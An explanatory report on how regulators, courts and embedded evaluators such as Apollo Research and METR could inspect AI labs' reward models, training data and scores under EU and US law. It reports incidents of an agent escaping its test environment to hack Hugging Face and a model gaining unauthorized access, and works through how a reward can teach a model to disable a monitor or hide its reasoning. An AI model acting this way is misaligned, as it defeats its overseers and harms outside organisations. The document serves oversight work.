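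For a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning, the literal answer to the question about optimization is the reward. If OpenAI had needed to answer it for the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, it could truthfully have written that the model was optimized to be correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and popular with users. It could also have listed each reward signal with its weight, which, unlike the first answer, would have shown how much the thumbs-up ratings counted.

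The next words in the Annex, "the relevance of the different parameters", give a regulator some basis for demanding the longer answer. In machine learning, "parameters" usually means a model's weights. Nobody can explain the relevance of billions of weights one by one, so the phrase could sensibly cover settings such as the share of each reward signal. But a lab could fairly reply that the phrase applies only "as applicable", and that the whole list applies only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", as the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* shows.

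The European Commission (2025) published the Code of Practice as a voluntary way for companies to comply. The Code turns the Annex into a form covering the methods and resources used to annotate data and the models used to generate synthetic data. A lab that filled it in properly would have to disclose if another company's model had supplied its answers, but it could describe its labelers in a few sentences without attaching their instructions.

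The Code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Its Measure 10.1 covers a further part of Annex XI, on testing and on changes to the model "including alignment and fine-tuning". RLHF is a form of both alignment and fine-tuning, so a lab that described its safety training without mentioning the reward would leave out a central part.

If the documentation is inadequate, the Commission can use Article 91 of the Act to request "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. This is probably the best legal way to obtain preference data, labelers' instructions and reward weights. The Commission has to state the purpose of the request and specify what the company must supply, so the AI Office would do better to ask for "the weight of each reward signal at each stage of training" than for "information about alignment". *The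 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The words "to assess compliance" also limit the request. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of models that carry them, but it does not prohibit flattery or a badly weighted reward. The Code names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A reward that teaches a model to deceive its supervisors would fall under loss of control, and severe sycophancy might count as manipulation. A fondness for goblins would fall under none of the four.

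### Access to the model itself

Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the documents are insufficient. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for access to model weights, source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and can ask to inspect and change the model's state while using it. It can also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The law therefore allows far more access than outside evaluators have usually received. The regulation took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

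Whether this covers a separate reward model depends on what counts as part of "the general-purpose AI model concerned". A company could argue that its reward model is a different model, never put on the market. It could also argue that the regulation mentions the infrastructure for hosting a model but not for training it. The saved training answers that OpenAI searched for mentions of goblins would be part of the training infrastructure.

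The Commission would reply that the list is open-ended and that companies must provide everything needed for the evaluation. Evaluators could hardly determine why a model deceives its users without the scores that rewarded deception. The Commission has a stronger case for source code, which the Act names, so it has a good claim to the program that combines the reward signals. If the policy grades its own answers, as DeepSeek's does, the grader and the model are the same, and only access to earlier checkpoints is in dispute.

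Two technical provisions would help with probes. The Commission can set minimum speeds for its access, which matters for a test as large as exhaustive token search. It can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company can't see the probes and train its next reward model to pass them.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contract they have had with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is meant to prevent conflicts of interest, but few people have examined a large lab's training from the inside, and most of them did so under contract. The regulation does not exclude them automatically, so the Commission will have to weigh their experience against the possible conflict in each case.

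### What Europe's secrecy rules allow

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code. The Commission may request only strictly necessary data, and must store it securely and delete it when it is no longer needed. Appointed experts have the same duties, and the Commission must check that they have adequate security before appointing them.

These rules restrict what the European Commission can do with a reward model after seeing it. They don't give companies a general right to refuse access because the material is secret, and a company that fails to provide access under Article 92 can be fined.

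If a case proceeds toward a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify its claims of secrecy document by document and supply redacted versions. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose a secret when there is an overriding interest in doing so. It must first give the company at least a week to object and, if the company objects, wait at least another week before disclosing. A lab therefore can't rely on a blanket confidentiality label to protect its rubrics.

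### The first European requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received one. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two parallel sets of questions, one on the safety and security of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency.

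The EU AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents.

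None of these public descriptions mentions rewards or labels, but the incidents would be a good reason to ask about them. An agent that breaks into another company's computers to finish a task may have learned to do so from a reward based only on whether it finished. The AI Office could ask both companies which signals were used to score those tasks and whether any of them penalized breaking rules.

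The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. An Article 91 request works best when the regulator already knows which document to ask for, and a labeler or engineer could use the channel to identify it.

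### The United States: publication first

American states mostly require companies to publish documents about their own safety practices.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What AI companies must publish | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Safety framework and a report on each new model | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same | None |
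| Illinois SB 315 | Framework and audits required from 2028 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Annual audit |
| California SB 813 | State must set criteria for auditors by 2028 | Nothing | Optional |
| California AB 1405 | Registry of auditors due by 2029 | Nothing | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one |

The core of SB 53, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires large developers to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These risks include a model helping to kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The report on each new model must include its release date, languages, intended uses and a summary of the risk assessments. A developer could comply fully without revealing that it uses a reward model.

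SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A lab could break the law by falsely telling the public that its reward never reads a model's private reasoning, if it knew this was untrue and offered it as a reason to trust its monitoring. An error like Anthropic's probably would not be illegal, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This provision gives the state no right to inspect the reward code, so the state would usually learn of a lie or an error from the lab or a whistleblower.

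The version of New York's RAISE Act enacted in December 2025 required an annual independent audit of each large developer's safety protocols and gave state officials access to unredacted copies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not require an audit, but it allows a new state office to consider additional reporting requirements. New York could therefore ask developers to describe their reward signals without passing another law.

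Under the New York and Illinois laws, the computing power used in reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold for regulating a model, but neither law requires the developer to describe what that training rewarded.

### Illinois: an audit of the company's own promises

Illinois has the first American law that makes large AI developers hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It applies to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

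"Necessary" means needed to check whether the company has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming compliance with companies' "own standards". If a lab promises in its framework that training will reward refusals to help build biological weapons, the auditor could reasonably ask for the reward scores of a few hundred refusals and compare them with the scores of answers that helped. If the lab promises only to test the finished model, the auditor has little reason to see any scores.

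This gives labs a reason to promise less, much as RewardBench's flags gave them a reason to hide their data. Illinois limits this problem by requiring every framework to cover ten subjects, including the risk that a model will get around oversight, but a company can write about each in general terms.

The lab may also require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Auditors can still search all the training answers if the lab provides the computers and software. Auditors who may only read documents would miss most of the patterns that earlier sections describe.

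The auditor's report must explain the method and the kind of information reviewed, so readers can at least tell whether the audit covered the reward. State officials receive a redacted report, whereas the European Commission can examine the evidence directly. An Illinois regulator who doubted the auditor's conclusion could not use this part of the law to make the lab show the state its reward model.

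California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the state to designate organizations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, but expressly does not require any company to hire one. A company might still want an audit, because courts can consider it as evidence if someone sues over harm. The criteria for designation refer to a system "in operation", which suggests that auditors would test finished products more than training. The other law, summarized in *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), will require auditors to register and to avoid conflicts of interest. Neither law gives auditors a right of access, though both may improve the supply of auditors.

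### Federal bills and older powers

U.S. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on September 24, 2026, that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports proposed penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. For reviewing reward models, whether the board could demand training records would matter more than the size of the fine.

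In the United States, lawsuits and congressional investigations have so far produced more documents than the new AI laws, as the New Mexico lawsuit and the Senate investigation of Meta showed. A court could also order a lab to produce preference data or reward scores if they were relevant to a claim. But lawsuits and congressional investigations usually begin after the harm, and by then the lab may have deleted the training records unless a law or a court had required it to keep them.

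### How far each law reaches

In the table, "explicit" means the law names the item, "arguable" means broader wording could cover it, and "absent" means the law gives a regulator or auditor no clear way to demand it.

| Jurisdiction | Origin of the data | Instructions and rubrics | Aggregation rules | Scores and probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Explicit | Explicit for labelers, arguable for graders | Arguable, as "algorithm mechanism" | Arguable, as technical and data support |
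| European Union | Explicit as a description, arguable for the records | Arguable, under Article 91 | Arguable, as what the model is "designed to optimise for" | Arguable, under Article 92 |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Arguable if the company's framework relies on it | Arguable on the same condition | Arguable on the same condition | Arguable on the same condition |
| New York, from 2027 | Absent unless the state adds a rule | Absent unless the state adds a rule | Absent unless the state adds a rule | Absent |
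| California | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| US federal AI law | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

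## What reviewers were given inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, outsiders came closest to inspecting a large lab's training rewards when OpenAI invited them in. In November it agreed to let four organizations work inside the company, on its own systems, in what it calls embedded assessments. One of them, Apollo Research, set out to learn whether training had rewarded OpenAI's models for working against their developers. Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about how much of that training Apollo would see.

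### The September pledges

On September 12, 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, urged the industry to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Embedded evaluators were to be the first step. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the companies committed to giving outsiders "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment. The blogger Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Anthropic made the pledge and Altman then matched it.

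Employee-level access would suit a review of the reward well. When OpenAI's staff traced the goblins, each search of the training records depended on what the last one had found, and a reviewer who has to name every record in advance can't work that way.

Nine days after the pledges, the research group GovAI published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommends that labs start at once with assessments of three subjects: how they monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned. Training rewards would come under the third. GovAI wanted the assessments to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

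OpenAI announced more limited agreements on November 16 and presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but he points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's September pledge, and he suspects the company of retreating from it. Transluce, one of the four assessors, agrees that the access falls short. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

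### The four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI said it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, and researchers to give context |
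| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, answers from training and testing, and monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | A place for its researchers inside the company, using Goodfire's own software |

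Apollo planned to send six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), much longer than the few days it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The material also differs from that in its earlier reviews of GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, in which it mainly tested a final or near-final checkpoint, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

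METR's agreement gives it the most freedom to follow leads. Within the one training run, METR sets its own priorities and can revise its searches and experiments as it looks for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the monitors.

Transluce has published the most detailed terms. Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The two organizations expect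 to follow this pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go directly to the committee. No regulator is involved, so if the committee sides with OpenAI, Transluce can only say publicly that it disagreed.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. A regulator could still learn from Goodfire's methods, but should not count its work as an independent review.

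### Whether training rewarded subversion

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines "subversion" as a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors. Switching off a monitor would be an example. Apollo is testing four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it in use inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

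Testing the finished model can't settle the first claim, because a deceptive model may behave well in tests. An earlier checkpoint might have been worse at hiding its deception. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) calls it very uncertain whether subversion is easier to detect partway through training, but considers it likely enough to justify looking.

Reviewers can use checkpoints to see whether a habit grew during training, but they need the reward scores to see what made it grow. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times. In two attempts, it switches off a monitor that is slowing it down and finishes the task. In the other six, it leaves the monitor on and finishes twice. If the reward is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, the average score is 0.5. The two attempts that disabled the monitor score 0.5 above that average, and the other six score 0.17 below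 it on average. Training would therefore make disabling the monitor more common, even though nobody designed a reward for it.

Suppose OpenAI's monitoring flags those two attempts. If the company scores them 0, the average falls to 0.25 and training discourages them. If it discards them before training, they have no direct effect. A reviewer who read all eight attempts but saw neither the scores nor the setting for handling flagged attempts could not tell whether training had encouraged the two, discouraged them or left them out. Apollo Research had listed the treatment of bad attempts among the details an evaluator must know, along with the training objective and the number of attempts per task.

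Apollo would therefore need several kinds of record, most of which it had asked for by name in July, including "RL environments and reward models". The last column of this table compares these records with the list OpenAI gave for the first stage of Apollo's assessment, as Mowshowitz quotes it.

| Record | What it would show | On OpenAI's list for Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Whether subversion became more common during training | Yes |
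| Example answers used in fine-tuning | Whether the model learned subversion by imitation | Probably, as "relevant training data" |
| Answers from reinforcement learning, with scores | Whether subversive answers scored above average | Possibly, as "relevant training data" |
| Reward models, graders and rubrics | Whether the reward would favor forms of subversion the model has not yet tried | Not named |
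| Reward code and training settings | How the signals combined, and what happened to flagged answers | Not named |
| Log of changes made during the run | Whether OpenAI repaired a faulty reward or only trained away the symptom | Yes, as "training intervention records" |

OpenAI's general description says assessors may receive source code, "based on what each evaluation needs", but the lists for Apollo and METR that Mowshowitz quotes don't include it. Apollo could argue that its first claim can't be judged without the code that computes the reward, and OpenAI's researchers could explain much of that code in conversation. Apollo had named reward models in July, but OpenAI's November list omits them, so Apollo may not be able to submit even one answer to a grader and see the score.

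The log of changes is the most useful item on the list. Apollo Research describes two ways a lab might react when a model starts cheating its grader. It can fix the grader and restart training from a point before the cheating began, or it can add new training data meant to overwrite the habit. Either may be reasonable once. But if staff repeatedly respond to alarming chains of thought by training on nicer-looking ones, the result is hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its reasoning. Reviewers couldn't see this pattern in any single dataset. Apollo also concedes that nobody yet knows how much intervention of this kind is too much, so reviewers who find the pattern in the log may not be able to tell whether the lab went too far.

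Subversion is probably easier to remove if it came from one bad set of example answers than if hundreds of training tasks each encouraged it a little. Apollo worries that a lab's own staff will be under pressure to conclude that a fault is the easier kind, which is a good reason to let outsiders see the scores across the whole training run.

### The dispute over scope

*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that early in December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI was treating the assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the complaint a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said OpenAI was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while talks continued.

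Chen's reply allows for wider access later, but in the words Faisal quotes, Chen doesn't say what the initial access would have been. Meinke doesn't say which part of which model's training he means. So outsiders can't tell whether the two men disagree about the facts or only about whether the offer was final.

Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo. In a memo that Faisal also quotes, it said the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to test the claims in Apollo's assessment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said even the original terms fell below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

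In July, Apollo Research proposed that a first pilot might cover only the training data between two neighboring checkpoints whose behavior differed sharply, or an old run whose secrets no longer mattered much. A narrow start made some sense then, because Apollo's aim was to develop methods and build trust. In November, however, it took on the task of judging whether training had rewarded subversion. A narrow sample could show that it had, but if Apollo found nothing, the rest of the training could still contain the fault. For example, if one set of tasks out of 200 rewards subversion, a reviewer who sees 20 sets chosen at random has a 10% chance of seeing the bad one. If the lab chooses the sets, nobody can calculate the chance.

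If OpenAI keeps to the narrow scope, an accurate title for Apollo's first report would name the part of training it examined. According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models and that the industry can host outside assessors instead. That argument is much weaker if the assessors can't examine enough to reach a conclusion.

### Talking to employees

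Some of what a reviewer needs to know about a reward appears only in employees' internal conversations, as with the Slack channel in the GPT-4o case. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, saying that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees.

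Apollo is one of the reviewers that can talk to employees, within limits. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. An unlisted engineer who thinks a grader is rewarding the wrong thing, and whose manager disagrees, could not discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

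OpenAI had fired three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, earlier in the autumn. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote to the company's oversight bodies that the firings, and what OpenAI said about them, had made staff afraid to work openly with outside experts. This is one side of a bitter dispute, but Korbak knew how such work had gone before because he had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. In a post quoted by NPR, he wrote that embedded auditing would succeed only if auditors really got employee-level access.

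### What the assessors may publish

Apollo Research plans two public reports, one on the incentives in training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It calls this "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot.

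Apollo also can't publish information from its discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that and say how it limits the findings. The rule protects readers from rumor and OpenAI from misquotation, but its effect depends heavily on what Apollo can access. For example, if a researcher said that a grader gave high scores to false claims of success, Apollo could use the grader's scores to confirm this in an afternoon and then publish it. Without access to the scores, Apollo would need OpenAI to attest to the claim.

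Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if the worst behavior turned up in one of those, the public report would omit it. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete version. This helps regulators slightly, because the European Commission would know who has the unredacted report and could try to request it under Article 91 of the AI Act.

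OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. Transluce will record the conditions of its work using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. If every assessor filled in the same form, readers could compare what each lab had allowed. For a review of training rewards, assessors would need to state on the form whether they could query the reward models, search the saved scores and read the reward code.

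### METR's assessment at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster too.

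METR measured the pace of research rather than the reward, but the result is still relevant. Anthropic did not remove an uncomfortable conclusion, and in a separate review METR said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. According to NPR, the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. Readers could still see the finding, but the redactions meant they had to take METR's word for much of it.

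The same kind of redaction would do more harm to a review of a reward model. An estimate of speed is useful as a single number, but a finding that "some tasks rewarded subversion" is not much use to a regulator who wants the fault fixed unless it also identifies the tasks, the signal that rewarded subversion, and the size of the reward. A lab would be most likely to redact those details.

### The companies' reasons

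Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

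The companies feared that the findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators could carry what they learned to a rival. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

The second measure, unlike the first, would limit a benefit of using outside evaluators. Apollo Research argues that they are valuable partly because they can build up rare expertise and use it at several labs. Applying the rule only to individuals would probably be tolerable. If it applied to whole organizations, a group like METR, which has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, would have to choose between them, and nobody could compare two labs' rewards with inside access to both.

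Another person told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Reward design is a clear example, because the weight a lab puts on obeying rules might help explain the Hugging Face intrusion, but a competitor could also copy that weight into its own training.

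## Trade secrets and security: the costs of disclosure and ways to limit them

If a lab opens its reward model to reviewers, rivals could copy the model or its data, developers could train to any test that leaks, and users' private conversations could get out. The evidence is stronger for some of these risks than for others. Each risk comes mainly from a few kinds of record, so reviewers can often answer a question without creating the worst risks.

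### What a rival could gain

Preference data and rubrics are expensive to produce but easy to copy. A competitor who obtained a private set of rubrics as large as HealthBench's would save a great deal of physicians' work. But there is little public evidence that rivals have copied such files. The closest case is Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics. If that is true, DeepSeek got the judgments by querying Claude, so shutting out reviewers would not have prevented it. Labs also give some of this material away, as OpenAI did with HealthBench and Moonshot did with its training rubrics.

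The risk of copying a reward model through its scores is better established, because Skywork did it openly with ArmoRM. Picking the higher-scoring answer in each of 59,539 pairs took about 119,000 scores. Anyone who could score unlimited answers of their own with a closed lab's reward model could do the same. The basic set of probes described earlier needs about 32,000 scores, but 14,000 are for single words, which would teach a chatbot very little. A limit on scoring should therefore depend on what the reviewer submits as well as how much.

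A stolen copy of the weights has no such limit. The thief could train a policy against it directly or use its gradients to find bad answers that score well. Because an ordinary chatbot doesn't consult its reward model when it replies, those answers would be most useful if the thief can get text into the lab's training data or if the lab also uses the reward model to filter answers in its live product.

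The reward model's weights, complete datasets and unlimited scoring access are the most sensitive things a lab could disclose, since each would help the recipient train a competing system. Labelers' instructions, a list of reward signals and summary results are the least sensitive. The exact weight on each signal falls in between, because a rival could copy the number in seconds but would learn little from it without knowing the signal's scale.

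### Leaked tests and private conversations

Reviewers also need to keep their test prompts secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training of roughly half of 31 models. They note that a promise not to log a reviewer's prompts may not prevent an accidental leak. A reviewer who sends prompts to a lab's ordinary server has to assume that the next reward model may be trained on them.

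Raw records also contain personal data. A thumbs-up is attached to a conversation, which may describe the user's illness or marriage. In copyright lawsuits, a court may consider millions of user conversations relevant. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI eventually had to provide access to 20 million. In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

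Courts have reduced the exposure by limiting disclosure to samples. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, one order covered 1% of the full dataset and excluded deleted and temporary chats. A protocol in Daily News v. Microsoft used two samples of five million rows each, which OpenAI had to try to anonymize before anyone used them. Removing names helps, but the details of a conversation can still identify someone. A reviewer counting how often flattery earned a thumbs-up can work mostly from totals and needs the text of only a small sample, to check that the software recognizes flattery.

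### Inspection in a locked room

Courts have a way to let outsiders search an AI lab's training data without removing it. In 2024, a federal magistrate judge in California adopted a protocol under which authors suing OpenAI would examine its data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Futurism described the arrangement as the first time OpenAI had let outsiders view its training data.

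The agreement in Bartz v. Anthropic, *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025) sets similar terms for training data and source code. Anthropic provides a secured computer with Python and common tools for statistics and text analysis. The plaintiffs' experts can ask for other software or supply their own five days ahead. They sign a nondisclosure agreement, show identification, and leave phones and other recording devices outside. They can take notes on a separate computer and list the files they find, but can't copy the data into their notes.

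To take an excerpt away, the experts save it in a "Print Request" folder with its file name and line numbers. Anthropic has five business days to produce it or object. If the two sides can't settle an objection, the plaintiffs can go to the judge. Anthropic may watch the experts only from outside the room, and only to make sure nobody copies or transmits the data. This right is much narrower than the one discussed for embedded assessments in 2026, which would have lab employees watch evaluators work.

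A reviewer could run most of the analyses in this report under such a protocol. Comparing the scores of saved training answers takes a few lines of Python, but probing the reward model would also require a machine that can run it, which the agreement doesn't provide for.

OpenAI gave The New York Times and the Daily News two virtual machines for searching its training data. In November 2024, its engineers erased the publishers' search results from one of them. *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024) reports that the publishers had to redo weeks of work. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folders. In a letter to the court, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential Evidence*, the publishers said they could no longer tell from the recovered files where OpenAI had used their articles.

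OpenAI, by contrast, says the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup and had wrongly been saving its searches on a temporary drive, which the change wiped. It says no real data was lost and the Times only had to run its searches again. On either account, the publishers' work depended on a machine that OpenAI controlled. Reviewers should keep their programs and notes elsewhere, and the protocol should provide a backup of their results that the lab can't erase on its own.

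In July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence, according to the Associated Press's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). One allegation, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, is that OpenAI concealed for two years that it had tools for finding the publishers' content in its training data and ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false". Whoever is right, a reviewer should ask at the start which search tools the lab's own staff use. OpenAI traced the goblins by having Codex compare training answers, and an outsider opening files by hand could not have worked as fast.

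Court inspection is also slow. The Times sued in December 2023, and the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in November 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. A lab may release several models in that time. A regulator could adopt the locked room and the right of appeal, but would need much shorter deadlines.

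### Running approved code on hidden data

Reviewers don't always need to see the data. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has built a system called PySyft that lets an outsider ask a question about records and receive only the answer. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains the method with a log of users' activity. For a reviewer who wants to know whether training rewarded flattery, it would work like this:

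1. The lab loads its saved training answers and their scores onto a server, with a mock copy that has the same columns but invented contents.
2. The reviewer downloads the mock copy and uses it to write a program. The program finds tasks with both flattering and plain answers, compares their scores, and counts how often the flattering answer wins.
3. The reviewer submits the program, and the lab reads it to make sure that it returns only the count.
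4. If the lab approves, the program runs on the real records.
5. The reviewer downloads the result, such as 232 wins in 400 pairs, without having read a single answer.

The lab has to check each new request for an average score against earlier ones, because a reviewer who gets the average for 400 answers and then for 399 of them can calculate the score of the one left out. A minimum group size doesn't prevent this, so the lab also needs a rule about overlapping groups.

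In the simple version, the lab learns what the test is by reading the program, and the reviewer has to trust that the lab ran it unchanged. A secure enclave addresses both problems. This is a processor with secret keys built in by its manufacturer. It encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it, and signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check the fingerprint, then the lab sends its model and the reviewer sends the test, both encrypted. The code runs only after both sides have approved it, and the enclave releases the result to whomever they agreed on beforehand.

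*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial used an old public model (GPT-2) and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for the secret material. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, but moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest of the time proposing, checking and approving the code.

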